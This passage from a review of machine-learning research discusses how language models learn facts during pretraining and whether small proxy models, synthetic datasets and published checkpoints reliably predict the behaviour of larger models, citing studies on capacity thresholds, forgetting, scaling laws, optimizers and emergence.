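For example, suppose a model has 100 units of capacity and the facts would fill 10. Each unit used for facts lowers the loss on biographies by 0.03, and the loss on web text includes a term of 100 divided by the capacity devoted to it (so A = 100 and α = 1). When all 100 units are devoted to web text, the last one lowers the web text loss by about 100/100² = 0.01. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, a unit lowers the overall loss by 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 if used for facts and by about 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 if used for web text, so the model stores no facts. The two reductions are equal at a ratio of 0.25, and by 0.3 the overall loss is lowest when the model stores all the facts. A model with twice the capacity would start storing facts at a ratio of about 0.08.

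This explains why extra training doesn't help below the threshold. The best use of the model's capacity leaves the facts out, however often they have appeared. When a model trains only on biographies, nothing else uses that capacity, so there is no threshold and the amount of facts the model can store grows linearly with its size.

The argument describes only where an ideal learner ends up, so it doesn't predict how long training takes or whether learning plateaus on the way. Like the regression theory of Huang and colleagues, it also assumes different kinds of data have nothing in common. But web text mentions real universities and companies, and learning to recall facts about real people might help a model recall facts about invented ones.

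### Predicting the threshold from small models

When the critical ratio is small, the condition simplifies to a power law:

r_crit ∝ 1 / (p M^(α+1))

If S people are equally common, p is proportional to 1/S, so the critical ratio grows in proportion to S. The frequency a single fact needs in the whole training text is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues first measured how the loss on web text fell with model size, which gave α = 0.283 and therefore a predicted exponent of 1.283. Then they divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained models of several sizes with a mixing ratio of 0.01. For each size, they found the frequency at which accuracy first dropped below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152.

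That is a fairly demanding test, because it uses the loss on web text to predict memory for facts. The remaining gap between the exponents still matters when extrapolating to much larger models. For a model 100 times larger, an exponent of 1.152 lowers the necessary frequency about 200-fold, whereas 1.283 lowers it about 370-fold.

The formula does less well on the main experiments. The larger model has nearly 6 times as many parameters as the smaller one (410 million versus 70 million) and a population 4 times as large (1.28 million people versus 320,000). Given a threshold between 0.25 and 0.3 in the smaller model, the formula with the measured exponent predicts one between about 0.15 and 0.18 in the larger. But the larger model had learned almost nothing at 0.3, possibly because it trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, while the theory assumes that training is complete.

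Gu and colleagues also looked for the power law in finished models by testing them on real facts, using views of the relevant Wikipedia pages to approximate each fact's frequency. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a fact needed for models to answer correctly generally fell as model size increased, roughly following a power law, though the slope differed between families. They then pooled 30 models and used the fit in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from its performance on these facts. The estimate was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The relationship seems real but is too loose to give precise values across model families.

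These results suggest that a small model may give no signal about how a large one learns. Someone who used the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 to compare two sets of biographies would see accuracy near chance for both, and could wrongly conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter.

Tests on a small model can also lead researchers to choose the wrong dataset for a larger one. At a ratio of 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the biographies of 1.28 million people. When Gu and colleagues kept only 720,000 of them, each person appeared more often and accuracy rose to 39.8%, equivalent to all the facts about some 290,000 people. With 800,000 people, accuracy was only 1.2%. Discarding nearly half of the biographies therefore helped this model, but a model large enough to learn about everyone would learn less from the reduced dataset. In continued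 pretraining on Wikipedia biographies of real people at a ratio of 0.1, a 410-million-parameter model also learned four times as many facts when the data included only half of the people.

The threshold may be predictable even when accuracy isn't. To predict it, researchers would need to raise the frequency of the facts until several small models learn them, measure the threshold at each model size, and extrapolate to larger models. In ordinary text, each fact has its own threshold. Gu and colleagues point out that these thresholds differ across a varied dataset, so its average accuracy may show no jump.

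### Gains and forgetting during pretraining

In an earlier experiment, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked the effect of individual encounters with a new fact. The researchers continued pretraining checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the original data, with inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A model saw each passage once, or ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either in the same words or in paraphrase. At every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of key phrases in test sentences. Some of these sentences were copied from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several statements.

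Each encounter raised the log-probability within a few dozen steps, after which it declined until the next one. Repeated encounters therefore added up to knowledge only if each came before the gain from the last had disappeared. To measure the decline, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the final peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

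where ℓ is the log-probability of the phrase at a given step and "before" is the last step before the first encounter. R fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t, so the loss between 100 and 200 steps was about the same as the loss between 1,000 and 2,000. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the totals were similar.

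The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter with a synthetic fact than the 1-billion-parameter model. Gains were no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. More training may therefore not make up for using a smaller model in an experiment meant to predict a large run, at least for this outcome.

The averages rose at the first encounter, with no sign of a plateau. This doesn't contradict the biography experiments. Even the earliest checkpoint had trained on more than 100 times as many tokens as a default biography run, so any general mechanism for recalling facts had probably formed long before. Adding facts to late checkpoints shows how a model learns once it has that mechanism, but very little about how the mechanism develops.

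Chang and colleagues extended their fitted lines to the point where R reaches zero and suggested that a model can never learn a fact that recurs less often than that, because it forgets the fact between encounters. The knapsack account also predicts a minimum frequency, but on the grounds that rarer facts aren't worth the capacity needed to store them. The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels, since updates from ordinary text could erase facts of low value. Chang and colleagues did not train models with facts on either side of their proposed limit, so it remains a hypothesis.

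The two studies found different effects of batch size. When Chang and colleagues made batches 16 times smaller, the longest interval, in tokens, at which a fact should still be learnable became dozens of times shorter. Gu and colleagues varied batch size by a factor of four and found slightly higher accuracy with smaller batches. This difference might arise because Gu and colleagues trained their models from scratch at a single batch size, whereas the OLMo models that Chang and colleagues used switched to smaller batches partway through pretraining. Small experiments usually use small batches, so it would be useful to know which result is more general.

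### Many experiments in one pretraining run

Inserting facts from the start of pretraining avoids the problem of late checkpoints but requires a complete training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in one run. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs. They repeated the run with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

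The knowledge experiment used four of the invented passages from Chang and colleagues, each paraphrased 10,000 times by a language model. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how much probability the model being trained gave to the right answers. The program inserted more paraphrases over the next 1,000 steps if that probability was below a rising target, and fewer if it was above. By the end of training, the model answered 25% of the questions about the passages correctly, and the paraphrases had made up 0.012% of the training tokens.

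This result is compatible with the thresholds of 25% or more in the biography mixtures, where individual facts were much rarer. Each of the four passages accounted for about 0.003% of the tokens. At a mixing ratio of 0.3 with 320,000 people, each person accounts for about 0.0001%, some 30 times less, and the model in that experiment was also far smaller. A mixing ratio is therefore not very informative without the number of facts that share it.

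Another of the ten experiments tested whether a result from purely synthetic training would hold in ordinary pretraining. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, small models trained only on generated arithmetic word problems learned to solve problems with more steps than any they had seen. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their training data with 500,000 such problems, none with more than ten steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 99.6% of one-step problems and 40% of six-step problems, compared with 39% and 5% for the same model without the added problems. On 11-step problems it scored 7.2%, compared with 4.6% without them and 4.3% for guessing. The model therefore showed some ability to solve problems longer than those it was trained on, as in the earlier work, but the effect was small and its accuracy was lower than that of the specialized models.

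The 179-million-parameter model could answer some questions about the invented passages, but it performed poorly on even the easiest problems. So whether a small model is informative depends on the ability being tested, even within one training run.

To test whether the ten experiments interfered with one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a checkpoint of the ordinary model, trained it for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by one experiment's material, and measured the outcomes of the others. They did this for each experiment and then for all of them together, because testing every combination would have taken 1,024 training runs. To check that the method can detect interference, they applied it to benchmark questions, where training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a related test by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects among their own experiments.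 The complete run ended with a validation loss of 2.610, compared with 2.609 for an equivalent run without the experiments.

A test of 100 steps can't rule out interactions that build up slowly. It also didn't work for one of the ten experiments, which depended on certain texts being absent throughout training. König and colleagues consider interference a central threat to internal validity in such designs, because everything in the run changes the same parameters. They note that researchers have rarely discussed it.

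Two factual-recall experiments in a shared run could interfere with each other. If one added a few people who appear very often in the data, it would probably change how quickly the model learned about the rare people measured in the other, as the experiments on pure biographies suggest. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. They also expect the method to work best for small changes to the data, which excludes mixtures with 30% biographies.

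### Fine-tuning in place of pretraining

Fine-tuning a finished model on invented facts takes much less compute than pretraining a model with those facts mixed into its text. The finished model has a realistic size and background, but it learns the facts through fine-tuning rather than pretraining. This puts construct validity at risk, because the experiment may not measure how models learn facts during pretraining.

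In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether language models can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, for instance by naming the city where someone's spouse was born. With real facts, a correct answer proves little, because the combination may have appeared in the training data. So they fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of the form "A is married to B, and B was born in C". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. They tested the models on the other 243.

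The models knew the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could reason in writing, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on the correct answers was about the same as on randomly shuffled ones.

Balesni and colleagues tested one possible reason. A Transformer processes its layers in order, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if it stores the first in an earlier layer than the second. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains should still work. The researchers trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers above them, but accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. Training the model to represent the intermediate person internally didn't help either.

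The models could often combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The models also succeeded with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The earlier failures therefore depended on how the models had acquired the facts, and don't show a general inability to combine separately learned facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can produce such spurious failures, as well as spurious successes from memorized answers.

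It is less clear which feature of the invented facts caused the failure. Python appears in very many training documents, alongside many other facts about it, while an invented spouse appears only in paraphrases of a few sentences. Pretraining a model on invented facts that appear in equally varied contexts would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of sparse data.

Fine-tuning can also give a misleading picture of learning over time. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) used real facts in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* They took about 9,000 Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places from an earlier training collection, updated them to the latest revisions, and continued training three chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the updated pages. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original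 ones unchanged. After each pass through the pages, they asked the models ten questions about every person or place.

The loss on the pages fell steadily, but recall did not improve steadily. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average share of the correct answer that appeared in the response rose from about 41% to at most 49% after two passes, then declined. The model learned and forgot facts about well-known subjects between passes, and it learned few facts about obscure ones. Scores on unrelated tests fell from the first pass onward, except with a method that kept the model close to its original state but also prevented most of the learning. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model for 100 passes on only the main pages, recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed.

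These results show that a falling loss is poor evidence that a model is learning to answer questions, though the model may still be storing the facts. It was trained on encyclopedia prose and tested with direct questions, so it may have answered some questions wrong because it couldn't retrieve a fact in an unfamiliar form, as in the experiments by Jang and colleagues.

The early drop in scores on unrelated tests resembles the collapse in recall when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography models on new people, so such damage isn't limited to tiny models with purely synthetic knowledge. In the biography models, further training on familiar people did no such harm, which suggested that unfamiliar names were the cause. But OLMo's scores fell even though the people and places in the Wikipedia study were already in its pretraining data. Possible causes are new facts that conflict with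 old ones, repeated passes through the same pages, and the change from conversation back to encyclopedia text.

Neither study is a good guide to what happens when new facts appear during pretraining. Chang and colleagues, like Bordt and Pawelczyk, kept almost all of the ordinary text in place, which works like the replay that helped the biography models recover. In the run with ten experiments, accuracy on benchmark questions held out from the training data was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% without the experiments. The collapse in the biography models is therefore better evidence of how later, narrow training affects a large model than of how that model first learns facts.

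## Small models trained on real text

Proxy models train on the same kind of text as their target, so researchers can study the effect of size separately from the effect of artificial data. If a proxy's prediction is wrong, the cause must be its smaller size, shorter training or hyperparameters.

### Extrapolating the loss

Proxies have the best record with pretraining loss. If a family of models divides its computation C between model size and data in a consistent way, its loss approximately follows a power law with a floor:

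L(C) = L∞ + A C^(−α)

L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that researchers fit these three numbers to small pilot runs and then calculate the loss for a larger C.

Suppose three pilot runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, reach losses of 3.80, 3.20 and 2.78. The second drop is 0.7 times the first, and under the power law every further drop shrinks by the same factor:

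| Computation | Loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | – |
| 10 | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.78 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.49 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.28 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.14 | 0.14 |

Continuing the series gives a floor of 1.80, and α is about 0.15. The last forecast is for a run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest pilot run. König and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek accurately forecast the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxy runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

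Forecasts over such distances are sensitive to small errors. If the third pilot run had reached 2.80 instead of 2.78, the last forecast would be 2.24 instead of 2.14, and the floor would be 2.00 instead of 1.80. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Small-Scale Experiments* when they fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 small runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Someone who compares two designs by extrapolating far enough is therefore mostly comparing two unreliable estimates of the floor.

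Leaving out the floor is worse. In tests on Pythia models, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a power law without a floor underestimated the loss at 12 billion parameters by 0.50.

The accuracy a forecast needs depends on its purpose. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the losses of models with up to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8%. An error of that size may be acceptable for estimating whether more data would help, but it is about 40 times the error of Marin's preregistered forecast. Marin's pilot runs were also much larger. One of the smaller runs in the same suite, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens.

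These forecasts also depend on the composition of the training text staying constant. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws for model and dataset size held only under that condition.

### How much tuning small models need

Earlier surveys had found scaling laws unreliable when researchers fitted them to models with 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie, Cho and colleagues blame poor tuning. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four random hyperparameter combinations at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

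Small models need this much searching because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical because, if data grow in proportion to model size, a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

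### Reproducing the failures of large models

Large Transformers sometimes fail to train at settings that work for smaller ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two such instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate.

One of them starts in the attention layers. The attention score between two tokens is

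z = q · k / √d

where q and k are vectors that the layer computes from the tokens, and d is their length. If both vectors grow during training, the scores grow with the product of their sizes. Attention then puts nearly all its weight on a single token, and training can diverge, meaning that the loss rises and doesn't recover. Other researchers had met this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Their remedy, which normalizes q and k before multiplying them, worked equally well in the small language models.

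Wortsman and colleagues then used small models to forecast a failure in a larger one. In their runs, training diverged whenever the largest attention score exceeded about 10,000. They fitted a curve to the scores at several model sizes and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they later trained that model without the remedy, it diverged, with a maximum score close to the forecast.

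The forecast worked because a measurable quantity rose steadily before the failure. A high learning rate also let small models reach the dangerous range, so the researchers could see where that range began. To check that large scores cause the damage, they forced large scores on a network with 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened at scores of around 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was worse than that of a network with no attention or feed-forward layers. The study covers only slow divergence and doesn't explain sudden spikes in the loss, from which training often recovers.

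Lourie, Cho and colleagues have since used small models to revisit whether normalization layers should come before or after the other parts of each Transformer layer, a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. In tests with up to 134 million parameters, models with normalization placed before, now the standard practice, were easier to tune and had better scaling curves over the tested range. Extrapolation was less clear, because placing normalization after eventually did better if each design's curve had its own floor. The researchers gave more weight to the results near the data, but they already knew the accepted answer, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast.

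Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models are more sensitive to the learning rate, while Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that larger models are easier to tune. The findings may differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the excess loss over a thousandfold range of learning rates, so a model that diverges at the high end scores badly even if it trains well at many lower rates. They also trained all model sizes for the same number of steps, whereas Lourie, Cho and colleagues used more data for larger models.

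### Choosing between datasets

To choose training data, researchers only need to know which dataset is better, not the exact loss. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small runs identify the better dataset. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three seeds per combination. They compared every pair of datasets by average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

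Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which dataset would do better with billion-parameter models in about 80% of the 300 pairs, with about 2% of the computation. Random guessing would be right for half the pairs. Perfect agreement isn't realistic, because at the largest size the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two percentage points for some datasets.

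Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes. The basic method fits a power law for the loss and then an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy:

Accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

None of the eight extrapolation methods gave better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of computation. In principle, extrapolation can show that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't. But each fitted curve adds errors, and in these experiments they seem to have cancelled out that advantage.

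Wang, Wu and colleagues, who had found that a slight change in learning rate can reverse a ranking, object that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset. Developers of a large model would tune the settings for the dataset they chose. When Wang and colleagues tuned the larger models separately for each of the 23 datasets, proxies with standard learning rates predicted the larger models' ranking only moderately well, with a rank correlation below 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings).

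Their remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, which raised the correlation above 0.92. They explain this with the approximate effect of a single training step on the validation loss:

Δ ≈ −ηg + ½η²c

Here η is the learning rate, g measures how well the update from the training data also reduces the validation loss, and c measures how much the curvature of the loss surface offsets that reduction. Suppose dataset A has g = 1.0 and c = 30, while dataset B has g = 0.9 and c = 10. Dataset A is better at learning rates below 0.01, and dataset B is better above that. At a tiny learning rate, the curvature term almost vanishes, so the ranking depends only on g.

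Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified type of network, that training with a small enough learning rate ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would. In their experiments, however, no target model had more than a billion parameters, and no run repeated its data. The method is also specific to ranking datasets. A small model trained with such a small learning rate may never reach the later stages of learning, so it may poorly predict when a large model acquires an ability.

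### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

Research on optimizers shows how easily poor tuning can look like an effect of size. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, but several newer ones, such as Muon, have been claimed to reach the same loss up to twice as fast. Muon adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, whereas AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needed. At about 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Many of the gains claimed for other optimizers had therefore come from comparisons with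 a poorly tuned baseline.

Wen and colleagues found that the best speedup over well-tuned AdamW was 1.4 times in the smallest models and about 1.1 times in the largest. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs implied that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Loss curves could also cross as the learning rate declined, so the optimizer with the lower loss partway through training didn't always have the lower loss at the end.

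Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the shrinking advantage to how researchers adjust hyperparameters for larger models. When Qiu's team used μP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the team kept the learning rate and weight decay constant across model sizes.

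Qiu and colleagues checked their settings for all four optimizers by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay in larger models, and found no improvement. Wen and colleagues describe a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. This favours the explanation by Qiu and colleagues but doesn't confirm it, because the two studies used different batch sizes, and the speedup of 1.1 came from models trained on eight times the usual amount of data for their size. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

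Some optimizers' advantages may depend on model size. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), optimizers that use only the sign of each update could beat AdamW in small models with large batches, but not in a 720-million-parameter model.

Such comparisons are difficult because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if loss falls as a power law in computation with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in computation. A 2% error in a loss forecast could therefore hide the whole advantage of these optimizers.

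### Single abilities and sudden emergence

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, fluctuated, improved abruptly, rose and then fell, or showed no trend.

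The 39% figure depends on the experiments behind it, because the same task can show different patterns in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Another test showed no trend in one study because the study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

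Pretraining loss is easier to forecast because it averages over an enormous number of predictions. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 3. When a model acquires it, the average loss falls by only 0.0003. A forecast within 0.2% of a loss of 2.5 can be off by 0.005, so even a forecast this accurate can be useless for predicting whether the model will have the ability.

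Small models are no help in studying an ability that emerges only above a certain size. Researchers disagree about how often sudden emergence reflects a change in the model rather than the way a test is scored.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to emergence with tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did well. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, so it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

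*DataDecide* supports this explanation for some tasks but not for others. On two programming benchmarks, the accuracy of small models was almost useless for choosing between datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models gave to the correct answer, they picked the dataset with the higher large-model accuracy about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, using probability instead of accuracy made almost no difference. The small models could predict which dataset would lead a large model to give the correct answers a higher probability, but not which would lead it to answer more questions correctly.

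Other evidence suggests that scoring explains only part of the problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work by Zhao and colleagues on abilities that remain "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics. In the experiments that mixed biographies with web pages, the loss changed abruptly at the threshold, so exact-match scoring can't have created that jump. In their 2026 review, Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen metric can reduce such irregularities but not eliminate them. A smooth metric is worth trying first, but researchers still have to show how it relates to the ability they care about.

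Researchers can improve a model without being able to predict when a particular ability will appear. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same pretraining loss. An architecture that reaches every loss with less compute should then also reach every ability with less compute. This argument doesn't work for comparing datasets, because changing the data changes which abilities go with a given loss.

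### The additional gap for synthetic tasks

A small synthetic experiment differs from a large training run in data as well as size. Suppose that, when comparing two options, a synthetic task picks the same winner as a small model trained on real text 80% of the time, and that small model agrees with a large one 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the synthetic task agrees with the large model in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The second term counts the cases where both errors occur and cancel out. The 80% agreement between small and large models is close to the result of *DataDecide*, but the 80% for the synthetic task is an assumption, and nobody has measured this agreement for most synthetic tasks.

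A small model trained on real text can help separate the effect of the training data from the effect of model size. If a model of the same size learns comparable facts from ordinary text without the plateau seen in the biography experiments, the synthetic data caused the plateau, and no large run is needed to show this. If the plateau remains, the effect of size is still unknown.

Synthetic data have one advantage for using small models to predict how large ones learn. Experimenters can raise the frequency of a fact or skill until a small model learns it, much as Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate until small models became unstable. Adjusting frequency is harder with ordinary text, because nobody controls how often most skills occur in it.

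Tuning matters for synthetic tasks too. The smallest biography model has 44 million parameters, close to the range in which Lourie, Cho and colleagues needed hundreds of hyperparameter combinations to get an accurate scaling law. Zucchet and colleagues tried five learning rates for each setting. Sweeping one important hyperparameter this way is more useful than trying five random combinations, and it may be enough to show that a plateau exists. It is less likely to be enough to measure how the plateau's length changes with model size, because a difference between two sizes could arise because one was closer to its best hyperparameters.

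## Checkpoints of large models compared with small experiments

Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can use published checkpoints, such as those of OLMo and Pythia, to check whether a pattern from small runs also appears in a model with billions of parameters. These comparisons are observational, so they can test predictions about the shape of a learning curve or the order in which abilities appear, but not predictions about the effect of an intervention.

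### Comparing two entities

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text with synthetic additions and then looked for the same stages of learning in OLMo-2 checkpoints. The task is to compare two entities, such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. A model can recall both areas and compare them, or it can take a shortcut and name the country that appears more often in its training text or the one in a particular position in the question. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the OLMo-2 training text, although Brazil is about 15 times larger.

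To find out which strategy a model uses, Chan and colleagues recorded its choice for every pair in both orders and fitted a logistic regression to the choices:

P(the model picks A) = σ(b + w₁ log(n_A/n_B) + w₂ log(v_A/v_B))

Here A is the entity mentioned first, n is how often an entity has occurred in training so far, v is its true value (such as its area), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant b captures any preference for the first or last position. At each checkpoint, the researchers removed one of the three terms and measured how much less accurately the regression predicted the model's choices. If a model always picks the first entity, the full regression predicts every choice. Without b, it predicts only half, a drop of 50 percentage points, because each pair occurs in both orders. Each phase is named after the term whose removal causes the largest drop (frequency, position or correct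 answer).

The regression describes a model's choices but doesn't identify the mechanism behind them. It also can't cleanly separate frequency from area, because countries that people write about more tend to be larger (the correlation between the logarithms is 0.62). Each term can partly replace the other, so the drops may understate how much either one matters. Even the largest of the three drops can be tiny.

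The small models had 163 million parameters and made two passes through about a billion tokens. Between 0% and 1% of those tokens were synthetic sentences that stated the result of a comparison in the same words as the test question:

| Share of synthetic sentences | Phases on the country-area task |
|---|---|
| 0% | frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.01% | frequency, then position until the end |
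| 0.1% | frequency, position, then correct answer from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | frequency, then correct answer within the first 1,000 steps |

Memorized comparisons don't seem to explain the last phase. With synthetic sentences at a share of 1%, Chan and colleagues left a fifth of the country pairs out of those sentences. The term for the correct answer became about as important for the omitted pairs as for the others.

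The first two phases, frequency and then position, also appeared without synthetic sentences. The synthetic data therefore affected only how long the position phase lasted and whether the third phase occurred. If a large model goes through the first two phases in the same order, that supports the use of small models trained on real text, but it provides little evidence about synthetic data.

### From 163 million to 32 billion parameters

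OLMo-2 trained on natural text without the synthetic sentences. Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of each model, with three wordings of each question. On the country-area task they found the following:

| Model | Tokens seen by the first checkpoint | Start of the correct-answer phase | Accuracy at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3 billion | never | 61% |
| 7B | 5 billion | never | 65% |
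| 13B | 9 billion | about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| 32B | 9 billion | about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

All four models went through a frequency phase and then a position phase, and the two largest went on to the correct answer. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because the 13B model scored 68% after only 17 billion tokens, long before the regression showed any sign of the correct strategy. It probably scored that high because naming the more familiar country is often right.

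The researchers then tested the 32B model on nine comparison tasks, such as people's birth years and films' box-office takings. Each task had two variants, one for the larger value and one for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the strongest of the three terms in 15 of the 18 variants, compared with an expected six if each term were equally likely to be strongest. Partial knowledge of the answers is an unlikely explanation, because the 15 include eight of the nine smaller-value variants, where naming the more familiar entity is usually wrong. However, the 18 variants are not independent, since each task supplies two of them.

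When two phases both appeared, they mostly came in the expected order, but some variants skipped a phase. On some tasks, even the 32B model never fully left the position phase. After 84 billion tokens, it named the second of two people as the younger for 72.5% of pairs, even when their order was reversed. At the end of training, it still named the first of two universities as the one with more students for 37% of pairs.

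The timing in the small models did not match that in the large ones. In the small models, the frequency phase peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, or about 260 million tokens. In the 32B model, frequency was still strongest on most tasks after 9 billion tokens. Because the public checkpoints begin so late, Chan and colleagues also repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training. Frequency was strongest throughout in seven of the nine tasks, though for films' release years the drop was never more than 2 points.

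This is fairly good evidence that small experiments can predict the order of phases, because it covers several tasks and four model sizes. The researchers had already seen how the small models behaved, but they didn't publish a forecast that specified what would count as a failure. They also had only one training run per large model, so the variation they report for OLMo-2 is between wordings of the question, not between seeds.

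The paper's causal conclusions apply only to the small models, where the researchers changed the data, and they acknowledge that they can't establish a causal role for data at large scale. The 32B model may have had a frequency phase because some countries are much more common than others in its training text, but checkpoints can't show whether it would have skipped that phase if trained on different text.

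### A threshold in data and a threshold in size

Chan and colleagues liken the small models that failed with too little task data to the OLMo-2 models that failed with too few parameters. The capacity theory of Gu and colleagues gives a reason to expect this similarity. In that theory, the critical mixing ratio falls as models grow, so adding either parameters or task data can bring a model past the threshold.

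The evidence for the two failures isn't equally strong, though. The model trained with 0.1% synthetic sentences had read about 660,000 tokens of comparisons when it began to answer correctly. The model trained with 0.01% had read only about 200,000 when training ended. It may have seen too few examples, and might have learned to answer correctly if trained more than three times as long. Gu and colleagues tested this possibility for biographies by greatly extending their low-ratio runs, but Chan and colleagues don't report extending theirs.

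For OLMo-2, lack of exposure is a weaker explanation. The 1B and 7B models were trained on about 4 trillion tokens of the same kind of text, ten times as many as the 32B model had been trained on when it started to answer correctly. But the models differ in batch size as well as model size. Each training step used about 2 million tokens for the 1B model, 4 million for the 7B model and 8 million for the two largest.

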